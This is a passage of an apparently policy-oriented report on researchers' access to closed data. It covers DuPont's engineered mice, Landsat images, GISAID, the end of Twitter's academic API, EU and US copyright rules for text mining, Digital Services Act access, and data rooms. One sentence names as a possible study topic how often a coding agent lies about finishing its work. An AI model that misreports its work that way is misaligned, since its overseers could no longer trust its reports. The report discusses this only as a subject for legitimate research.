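Most of the extra research was therefore on new subjects. The increase in citations also grew, from 15% in the years up to 2003 to 32% from 2004 to 2006, as one would expect if new lines of work take years to develop.

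The two agreements had different effects. Citations to Cre-lox articles rose 78% in basic research journals and fell 21% in applied ones. Citations to Oncomouse articles rose 56% in applied journals, with no clear change in basic ones. Murray and colleagues point out that before the agreements, researchers could get Oncomice but feared DuPont's claims on any product, whereas they could hardly get Cre-lox mice at all.

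The Cre-lox results rest on only 52 mice, and citations to the Oncomouse articles had begun to rise before the agreement. Some scientists may also have switched to DuPont's mice from the comparison mice, which would exaggerate the effect. The version Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) published eight years later also found more newcomers and more varied research. It adds that openness didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, so scientists apparently didn't need tighter control to keep making them.

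Sampat and Williams found no such effect for gene patents. But a patented gene's sequence was public, while a scientist who needed a Cre-lox mouse had to get the animal from someone else.

### Landsat images

NASA's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the American government handed the programme and its archive to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share the images. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists pass them on for free.

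*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that a typical study needed two images of each of three areas to see what had changed. The six images would have cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards. Another group could then use the same images for free.

Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 publications from up to 2005 that used or mentioned Landsat. The number published each year grew before 1985, levelled off under the private operator, even though the operator marketed the images heavily, and rose steeply after 1995. Earth and environmental science as a whole had no such turning point.

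Other things changed in the 1990s too, including the spread of the web, so Nagaraj and colleagues also compared different parts of the Earth. By 1985, some areas had many good images, while cloud and technical faults had left others with few. Easier access should matter most in the areas with many images. After 1995, the number of papers on these areas roughly tripled relative to the others. The number of highly cited papers grew even faster, which is evidence against the worry that cheap data mainly attract weak research.

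Most of the growth came from outside the top 50 universities and outside high-income countries. Scientists in parts of South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China began publishing with Landsat data. After 1995, newcomers introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for teams that included an earlier user. Outside the United States, the new locations were on average about 3,200 kilometres from the scientists who studied them. If earlier users had studied the same places, the average distance would have been about 5,800 kilometres. One Chinese study used the images to follow a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might well have ignored.

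The evidence on who gained is weaker than the evidence that research increased, because it describes what happened after 1995 without separating the effect of access from the general growth of science in countries such as China. The main result holds, though, when Nagaraj and colleagues leave out Chinese locations. They also can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of permission to share, because both came in the same year. Even at the lower price of $2,500 an image, a poor laboratory would have struggled to buy many, so permission to share may have mattered at least as much. Unclear rules on sharing had also discouraged scientists from studying Celera's genes.

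In 2008 the US government made Landsat satellite images free online. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially and that other programmes, including Europe's Copernicus, adopted similar policies.

### Virus sequences and GISAID

Landsat's single owner could open the whole archive by changing its rules, but virus sequences come from laboratories all over the world, and each has to decide whether to share. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett (2017), in *Data, disease and diplomacy*, interviewed more than 20 people about why many didn't share. Scientists feared that others would analyse their sequences and publish first. Governments worried that news of an outbreak would hurt their economies, and poorer countries suspected that companies would use their viruses to make vaccines that those countries couldn't afford. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then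 had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sharing its virus samples.

An American flu database had tried to reassure such countries by putting H5N1 sequences behind a password. Scientists without the password complained that access was limited to a select group. More than 70 people signed a published letter calling for a different system, as Shu and McCauley recount in *GISAID* (2017), and the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data opened in 2008.

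GISAID is free, but users have to identify themselves and promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences, to try to collaborate with them on publications, and not to share the data outside GISAID. These conditions seem to have persuaded many laboratories to share. GISAID expanded to coronaviruses during the pandemic and now holds over 17 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19. GISAID (2026) says that the average nation shares 90% of its sequences of this virus nowhere else. Laboratories could have used open archives such as GenBank, which allow anonymous downloads, so most apparently preferred GISAID or at least found it more convenient.

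That figure doesn't measure what the conditions achieved, because there is no comparison group of laboratories that GISAID asked to share without conditions. GISAID calculated the figure itself, and its list includes places such as Niue, with 39 sequences. If every nation counts equally, the average is a poor guide to the total number of sequences missing from open archives. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett's praise for GISAID is also based partly on interviews with people who helped create it.

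The same conditions gave GISAID considerable power over users. In *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists told Science about an opaque application process, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. A researcher who builds family trees of the virus lost access to GISAID's packaged files, according to Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. She then had to download sequences 10,000 at a time from a database of more than 700,000, and her trees fell behind.

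In March 2023 GISAID (2023) told a group of scientists studying the origin of COVID-19 by email that it had suspended their access after complaints about their use of certain data. The Hindu reports that GISAID restored it the next day, after they proved that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team. François Balloux, a geneticist, suggested that GISAID may have valued keeping Chinese contributors more than getting an analysis sooner. If so, it was keeping its promise to contributors in a way that disadvantaged its users.

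A longer dispute concerns Nextstrain, a project whose website shows how viruses are evolving. GISAID had supplied it with a regularly updated file of coronavirus sequences since early 2020, but the updates stopped on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher write in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID told them that its resources were limited and that too few people downloaded the related data packages.

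GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends this decision and three similar ones. It accuses the operator of one dashboard of letting anonymous users download data on more than 17 million viruses, and another scientist of passing on login details. It stresses that all four people kept ordinary access. But ordinary access is of limited use to a website that must regularly process millions of sequences. Nextstrain also had little standing to complain, because GISAID makes agreements only with individuals. In an exchange that Nextstrain (2025) released, GISAID insisted its agreement was with Trevor Bedford personally.

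GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and return the results, much as Anthropic ran outsiders' questions in its pilot. Bedford and Neher considered this unworkable because they change their methods continually, and they also wanted to keep their analyses clearly separate from anyone else's. They were open to GISAID publishing results under its own name. GISAID says the two never followed up.

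Bedford and Neher report in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that by February 2026 they had put their analyses of GISAID data on hold indefinitely. They still use open archives to update a version every week, but it has less data from the many countries that submit mainly to GISAID. They say the closures hinder the search for new variants. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many variants scientists found late or missed.

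Replacing GISAID would be difficult. Think Global Health calls it an unaccountable organisation, but also criticises the main open archives for having almost no rules and allowing anonymous downloads. Pathoplexus, a newer database run by scientists, is growing slowly. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a deadlock between governments at the World Health Organization over the terms for sharing dangerous viruses.

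### Social media posts

Social media data are the closest of these cases to AI usage data, because a company holds its own users' records and decides who else may analyse them. Until 2023, academics could collect about 10 million posts a month from Twitter for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free academic access. Dang, a Reuters journalist, reports that the company, now called X, charged $100 to $42,000 a month for its new plans. The $100 plan included 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the earlier amount. A former employee told Dang that the company urgently needed revenue.

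The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigned against the charges, predicted in a letter published by Common Dreams (2023) that they would endanger over 250 projects. That September, at Reuters' request, it surveyed 167 researchers and learned what had happened to 151 projects.

| Outcome by September 2023 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 30 | 20% |
| Stalled | 47 | 31% |
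| Moved to another platform | 27 | 18% |
| Continued | 47 | 31% |

Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study blamed the changes to data access. Fear of lawsuits also contributed. In July 2023, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports critical of the company, and 104 of the 167 respondents said they worried about legal action.

These percentages probably overstate the damage to the field. The Coalition sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people with a ruined project had more reason to reply. Some projects would have failed anyway. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a conference talk that put the affected share at about 60%, but the talk was probably about the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, said in a CJR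 *Q&A* (2023) that all research on Twitter had "effectively ended". Her figures contradict this, although some of the continuing projects could no longer collect much new data.

The closure also ended tools that many other studies relied on, including Botometer, which a team at Indiana University built to detect automated accounts. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete the datasets they already had. Research on X now depends on such datasets, which become less relevant as the platform changes.

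Researchers who left X most often chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. But Reddit was also restricting access to its data. In 2023 it cut off Pushshift, an archive researchers used to download Reddit posts in bulk, and later allowed only Reddit moderators to use it. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the main tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Moving away from Twitter had some benefits. Bruns notes that researchers had studied it more than its popularity with the public justified. But researchers still tend to choose a platform for its data rather than its number of users.

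Platforms now offer research access by application, partly because European law requires it. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes applications refused without a proper explanation and data tools that barely work. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) adds that some platforms ask to see papers before publication, and cites tests in which TikTok's research tool left out public posts. Outsiders can find such gaps by comparing the tool's results with the public website, but nobody outside an AI company could check its conversation logs this way.

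Twitter's closure was also easy to notice because researchers had years of work to lose. AI companies never gave outsiders general access to their logs, so the loss is mostly of studies that nobody has started, and a similar survey of alignment researchers would find few cancelled projects.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Could outsiders recreate the data? | Did conditions encourage sharing? | Did poorer or newer researchers lose most? |
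|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's mice | Yes, in 18 months or more, but at legal risk | No, they discouraged it | Newcomers probably did; wealth not measured |
| Landsat | Not past images | No, the operator banned it | Probably both |
| GISAID | Only if laboratories also submit elsewhere | Probably | Unclear |
| Social media | Partly, by copying posts or asking users to donate them | Little sign of it | Not measured |

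Old satellite images are the closest match to conversation logs, since outsiders can't recreate either. Landsat's restrictions did less permanent damage than they might have because the archive survived, and scientists could study the 1980s once access improved. Opening chatbot logs in the future would help only if the company had kept them, but privacy is a good reason to delete them.

Conditions worked best where they protected people who could otherwise have refused to share. GISAID's terms addressed the fears of laboratories and governments, while DuPont's mostly protected DuPont. For chatbot data, users are in the position of those laboratories and governments. Firm limits on who may read donated conversations might persuade more users to donate. Letting a company approve papers wouldn't make users more willing to share, though it might make the company more willing.

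The evidence on poorer researchers comes almost entirely from Landsat. Even researchers at well-funded American universities said they couldn't pay X's prices, so that closure may have hurt rich and poor alike. GISAID's conditions were partly meant to help poorer countries, and its best-known disputes involve prominent scientists. But smaller health agencies that rely on tools such as Nextstrain may have lost more than the people who run those tools.

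The evidence on newcomers is better. In both the mice and Landsat studies, easier access brought in new people who worked on new subjects. No one would have foreseen either influx. Established groups kept publishing about Landsat images at a fairly steady rate while the restrictions lasted. A steady flow of alignment papers from the few groups that AI companies trust would likewise reveal little about the research that others might have done.

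## What rights and arrangements give researchers access to closed data?

Access to DuPont's mice and to Landsat images depended on what their owners chose to allow. Researchers sometimes have legal rights that don't depend on the owner's permission. Copyright law lets them copy some text for analysis, and a European law on large online platforms lets them request records from companies. Where no such right applies, either the owner has to agree to share the data or someone has to pay for a substitute.

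### Europe's two exceptions for mining

Collecting a corpus means copying it, and copying usually requires permission from the author or publisher. A text and data mining exception removes that requirement when the purpose is analysis by computer. The European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), contains two such exceptions, in Articles 3 and 4.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and archives, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders can't opt out, and they receive no compensation because the directive treats any harm to them as minimal. Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, but rightholders can opt out. Margoni and Kretschmer say Article 4 entered the negotiations late, after a Dutch proposal.

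| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can a rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid mining? | No | Yes |
| How long may copies be kept? | As long as research needs them, including for checking results | As long as the mining needs them |

If a Polish news site is free to read but its robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers, a Polish university can still copy the articles to study how news about AI affects a model's behaviour. A start-up would have to ask for permission. Openly licensed corpora contain very little news, so the university's right to copy matters for experiments like the one by Tice and colleagues.

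The requirements for a valid opt-out under Article 4 are still in dispute. Lawenda reports that German law requires a machine-readable form for online works, while Slovak law requires no particular form. A photographer's lawsuit against LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes image datasets, raised the question of whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough. A Hamburg appeals court called the matter disputed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026. It is also unclear whether a default set by a company such as Shoptet counts as the site owner's decision.

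In a Hungarian case against Google, also undecided in October, the EU's Court of Justice must decide the more basic questions of whether training a language model involves copying in the legal sense and whether Article 4 applies. EU law defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. Articles 3 and 4 both use this definition, so a narrow reading of Article 4 could restrict universities too.

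### What the European rules leave unsolved

Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access licences and anything freely available online. A university therefore has to pay for text behind a paywall before it can mine it. Article 3 also permits copying a page but doesn't oblige anyone to deliver it, so a university whose crawler is blocked at the network level can't get the text it has the right to copy. The directive allows proportionate measures to protect a site's security. It also requires governments to act if technical protections prevent people from using the exceptions, but this is little help to a doctoral student who needs the pages this year.

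Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* that the lawful-access condition can make Article 3 hard to apply or even inoperable. For example, a website might claim that its terms give lawful access only to human readers. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* rejects the idea that the condition lets rightholders prohibit mining by contract. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a publisher could avoid Article 3 just by rewording its terms.

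Sharing a corpus is harder than collecting one. The directive lets researchers keep copies in a secure environment, and governments can appoint trusted bodies to store them. German law also lets researchers share copies with a defined group for joint work, and with people checking the results. But Article 3 doesn't permit a university to post the corpus online, the way the Allen Institute posts the data for Olmo. The university could publish its collection code and a list of web addresses, but some pages would have changed or disappeared by the time anyone used them.

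Releasing a trained model can bring in another law. The EU's AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market to respect Article 4 opt-outs, even if the model is open-source. Guidelines from the European Commission generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model from *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, required about

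$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

That is less than a quarter of the threshold. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on roughly six trillion tokens and exceeds the threshold more than tenfold. Small experiments therefore have more legal freedom than the larger ones needed to check whether their results hold at scale.

Researchers outside institutions have weaker rights. To qualify under Article 3, an organisation must have research as its main purpose and either be non-profit or have a public-interest mission. It can partner with companies, but no company that controls it may get preferential access to its results. A nonprofit alignment laboratory would probably qualify, unless an AI company controlled it. Someone working alone can usually rely only on Article 4, although German law extends the research exception to individuals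 doing non-commercial research.

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining. Judges decide in each case whether copying is "fair use" by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

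| Case | Decision on training | Highest court to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use, but Anthropic wrongly acquired pirated books | Trial court; settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use on the evidence presented | Trial court |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Not fair use | Appeals court |
| Authors and newspapers v. OpenAI | None yet | None |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | None yet | None |

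ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 and ended the case before an appeals court could review the trial judge's finding that training was lawful.

The same judge also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper. Universities could save a great deal of money by doing the same. Ten thousand second-hand books at $15 each would cost $150,000 plus scanning, while licences would cost about $50 million at the price reported for HarperCollins titles. But other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

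Meta won its case largely because the authors produced too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. The judge warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other circumstances.

The Ross case is the only one that an appeals court has decided. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes, the summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Ross's fair use defence on 29 September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the court saw little new in a company copying a rival's material to compete with that rival.

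Lawyers disagree about how much this matters for language models. Ross's system found existing court opinions and, unlike a language model, didn't generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the appeals court stressed this difference. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rightholders' view that the reasoning applies more widely. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all. Copyright usually doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, and many headnotes closely follow what a judge wrote.

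*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticises the trial ruling in the Ross case for not dealing with earlier decisions that allowed plagiarism detection and the scanning of library books for text analysis. Those decisions are the best precedents for academic mining, and the trial ruling also left open whether universities can rely on them. The appeals court's ruling binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, not in New York or California, where the main cases against AI companies are.

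The New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft may be more important. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have asked the judge to decide on fair use without a trial. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes the California judge in the music publishers' case as open to Anthropic's defence, but at a later hearing, covered in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called the company's arguments "slippery".

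A university study has a stronger claim to fair use than a commercial chatbot, because it makes no money and its models rarely compete with a newspaper. But one of the publishers' arguments could affect universities too. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, argues in its brief that a market for training licences now exists and that lost licence fees count as harm. It cites a 1994 decision against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court found that this wasn't fair use, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence. Texaco was a business, so the decision doesn't settle what universities can do. Still, the more publishers sell research licences, the easier it is to argue that researchers should buy one.

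American law limits the financial risk for some researchers. If employees of a nonprofit university, library or archive reasonably believed that their copying was fair use, a court can't make them pay the fixed damages that copyright law otherwise allows. This protection doesn't cover people working alone or other kinds of nonprofits. It would also be hard to claim for pirated books after the Anthropic case, and at the rate set in that settlement, ten thousand pirated books would cost $30 million.

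### How library contracts remove these rights

American researchers can also lose their fair use rights by contract. University libraries sign licences for journals, e-books and databases, which can forbid uses that copyright law would allow. Samberg and Hansen, from UC Berkeley's library and the Authors Alliance, quote a clause that a commercial publisher recently proposed. It bans using the publisher's content to develop or improve any AI tool that people outside the university can use. Researchers may put limited portions of the content into another organisation's tool if the tool runs in a closed environment, but they can't train it on the content.

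Samberg and Hansen applied the clause to published research. In 2017, chemists trained a model on 12,000 papers about making metal oxides to predict the results of different conditions. Under the clause, they couldn't have released it. For a 2019 study of how ideas about social class changed over a century, researchers trained existing language tools on millions of books. That training would have broken the clause even if nobody had released the results. In 2023, researchers trained an open-source program to extract information about porous materials from papers. The clause would have prohibited both the training and the release.

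The clause would bar alignment researchers from further training an open-weight model on licensed medical journals, even on a computer with no internet connection. They couldn't test, for instance, whether better medical text makes a model more honest about uncertainty. However, Samberg and Hansen show only what one proposed clause would have prevented, and nobody seems to have counted how many projects such clauses have stopped.

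Publishers can answer that a subscription pays only for reading and that they sell training rights separately. Taylor & Francis and Wiley have earned tens of millions of dollars from such sales. If a university trained a model on a publisher's journals and released it publicly, a company could get much of the journals' value without paying. This worry is reasonable for models that can reproduce or replace articles, but it is a weaker reason to ban a tool that only extracts chemical properties, since copyright doesn't protect facts.

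The librarians' best bargaining point is that publishers already have to accept mining in Europe, where clauses forbidding it can't be enforced against research organisations. Samberg and Hansen have written model contract language that other libraries can use. A small college probably can't threaten to walk away from a deal as the University of California can. A law like Article 7 of the EU directive, which voids contract terms that contradict Article 3, would protect both institutions.

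### Required access under the Digital Services Act

Copyright exceptions don't help with conversation logs, because outsiders have no lawful way to get a copy. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses this problem for social media. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly EU users and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

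Researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on its service, such as public posts. Both academics and researchers at nonprofits can do this. To get non-public data, a researcher must belong to a research organisation as the copyright directive defines it, which excludes people without an institution. The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and publish the results free of charge.

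Researchers apply for non-public data through an online portal, either to the national regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. They explain which data the study needs, why, and how they will keep the data secure. If the regulator in the company's country approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. An objecting company must suggest another way to provide access, and the regulator decides.

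This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Regulators must publish an overview of each request they approve, so outsiders will see what kinds of data researchers obtain. Enforcement has begun with public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to that data.

Article 40 applies only to designated services, so a chatbot that is part of one is the most likely to be covered. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok on X, which suggests that it regards the chatbot as part of the platform. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But if ChatGPT were designated as a search engine, it would still be debatable whether Article 40 covered conversations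 that involve no search. Claude's coding agent and models that businesses use through an API fit the law's categories poorly.

The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, harm to elections, or serious effects on people's mental health. A study of chatbots that encourage delusions would easily qualify, but a study of how often a coding agent lies about finishing its work might not.

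Companies have some reason to resist giving access. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) points out that competitors could use a model's logged answers to build a cheaper copy. That risk is a reason to let vetted researchers work with the logs in a secure environment instead of downloading them. CDT's report also suggests that lawmakers let companies test such programmes without fear of legal penalties.

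The AI Act applies to the companies that build models, but it requires only a public summary of their training content. Researchers could learn from a summary which websites a company used most, but they couldn't search it for a particular document or train a model on it.

### Voluntary and public arrangements

Researchers who have no legal right to closed data depend on agreements or public money for access. The arrangements below differ most in who can stop a study and whether anyone else can check it.

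| Arrangement | Cost to the researcher | Who could block a study? | Can others repeat it? | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tier in a licence | Often low, within a subscription | The seller | Yes, if they have the same licence | Rarely a problem for published text |
| Collective licence | A standard fee | Nobody, if the terms cover research | Yes, for the same fee | Rarely a problem for published text |
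| Secure data room | Little money, much time | Whoever runs the room | Only inside the room | Strong |
| Publicly funded dataset | None | The funder, before collection | Yes | Depends on consent and on how the data are released |
| Funder's release rule | None for later users | Nobody, after release | Yes | Needs exceptions for sensitive data |

A research tier gives universities cheaper or broader rights than commercial buyers get. The scientific publisher Elsevier, for example, has long let researchers at subscribing institutions mine its journals through an API for non-commercial purposes. The library pays for the subscription, and the publisher must agree to the terms. The provider can later withdraw these rights, as Twitter did with its free academic access. A multi-year contract would reduce that risk, especially if it let researchers keep the copies they needed to verify published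 results.

Collective licensing replaces many separate negotiations with one. An organisation that represents thousands of authors and publishers sells a single licence and divides the money among them. Peukert, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, lists licences that cover AI from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. He also proposes a licence that the law would require rightholders to grant, so that any developer could train on copyrighted web text for a regulated fee. A public body would review the rates, and larger AI companies would pay a bigger share.

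Some would object that fixed rates discourage private deals and might undervalue a newspaper's archive. Peukert, who discloses that VG WORT represents him as an author, replies that a patchwork of exclusive deals would do more damage, because only the richest companies could afford them. His main concern is competition between AI companies, but a fee that rises with company size could also be close to zero for a university. In Europe, even a small fee would leave research organisations worse off, because they already have the right to mine for free. A licence also wouldn't give researchers the text itself, so the law would have to require access separately.

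Secure data rooms let researchers analyse records they can't take away. The HathiTrust Research Center lets scholars analyse copyrighted books on a virtual computer, and checks their results before releasing them. A similar room for conversation logs would need an AI company's agreement and funding for staff. It would allow closer study than Anthropic's pilot, because researchers could read the conversations behind a category.

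These rooms can protect privacy further with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published number. The noise has to be large enough that one person's records barely affect the result. Formally, if $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ only in one person's records, and $M$ is the method that produces the published result, then for any set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

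A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives more privacy. At 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A standard way to achieve this when counting users is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That error would be trivial if 1,000 users encountered a particular failure, but if only ten did, the noise would be larger than the count more than a third of the time. Rare failures are often the most serious, so a data room for alignment research would need to let some trusted people see exact figures.

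A company that runs its own data room can also make mistakes that researchers can't see. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had supplied to academics left out about half of its American users, after a researcher noticed that the data didn't match figures in one of the company's public reports. An independent host that received the complete records could catch more of these errors. But the company would have to trust the host with the logs, and users would need to know that another organisation held them.

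Researchers who use publicly funded datasets don't have to depend on a company. HPLT, an EU-funded project, publishes multilingual text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. No comparable public project keeps an up-to-date panel of chatbot users, but one would be fairly cheap. Paying 10,000 people $50 a year each for their conversations would cost $500,000 a year before staff and security, less than a fifth of the cost of training Olmo 3's largest model.

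CDT recommends that AI companies build a way for users to send their chat histories to researchers. It also wants the law to protect tools, such as browser extensions, that collect conversations with the user's consent but without the company's permission. Donors wouldn't be typical of all users, but a public body could reduce that problem by recruiting a representative panel, as national surveys do. Access to the full conversations would still have to be restricted to protect privacy, but the panel's managers could let any qualified group apply.

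Funders can also require grantees to share data. Since 2023 the NIH has asked grantees to plan to release their data by the time they publish or the grant ends, a slower timetable than the Bermuda rules. A funder such as the UK AI Security Institute could require prompt release of preference data and expert judgements from the alignment projects it supports. The funder would have to pay for preparing and storing the data, and grantees would have to accept the risk that someone else publishes first.

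Such a rule would have to allow restricted access to some data, as the owners of the hazardous papers in *Deep Ignorance* did. Detailed judgements of dangerous biology answers, for example, could help people who want to cause harm. The rule also wouldn't cover the logs and training data of companies that don't need grants. Governments have more influence over those companies as customers. A health service that buys a chatbot could require in the contract that approved researchers can study how it answers patients.

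### Could research access become a route to commercial training?

Rightholders' strongest reason to resist research exemptions is that companies might use them to avoid paying. A nonprofit could collect text under the exemption and release a dataset or a model, and a company could then build a product on it. Something similar has already happened with LAION, which published links to billions of captioned images. Stability AI trained its commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images from that collection. In 2024, the Hamburg trial court accepted LAION's copying as scientific research and found that companies' later use of the free dataset didn't make LAION's purpose commercial.

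The damage would also be hard to undo. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, a paper from Sony AI, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out that opting out is ineffective once a model has trained on a work. Other models can then learn from text that the first one generates, and nobody can trace the original author. They also cite evidence that some crawlers ignore robots.txt or disguise themselves to get past it, so rightholders have reason to doubt promises of good behaviour.

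Article 3 protects the organisation that does the research, and that protection does not extend to a company that copies the same works. The company needs its own legal basis, in Europe usually Article 4, under which rightsholders can opt out. The directive also excludes from Article 3 any organisation that a company controls and could use to get preferential access to results. Storing datasets securely would prevent most of the remaining leaks, but it would also rule out the fully public corpora that make Olmo so useful.

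Trained models are the harder case, because a company can use a downloaded model without copying its training text. A university could release the model under a research-only licence. This would restrict law-abiding companies but would be difficult to enforce against others, and some researchers would have less freedom than under a fully open release. Most alignment experiments pose little commercial danger, since few companies would want a 7-billion-parameter model trained to test the effects of bad examples. Lawmakers could reasonably let researchers share models of that size freely and attach conditions only to much larger ones.
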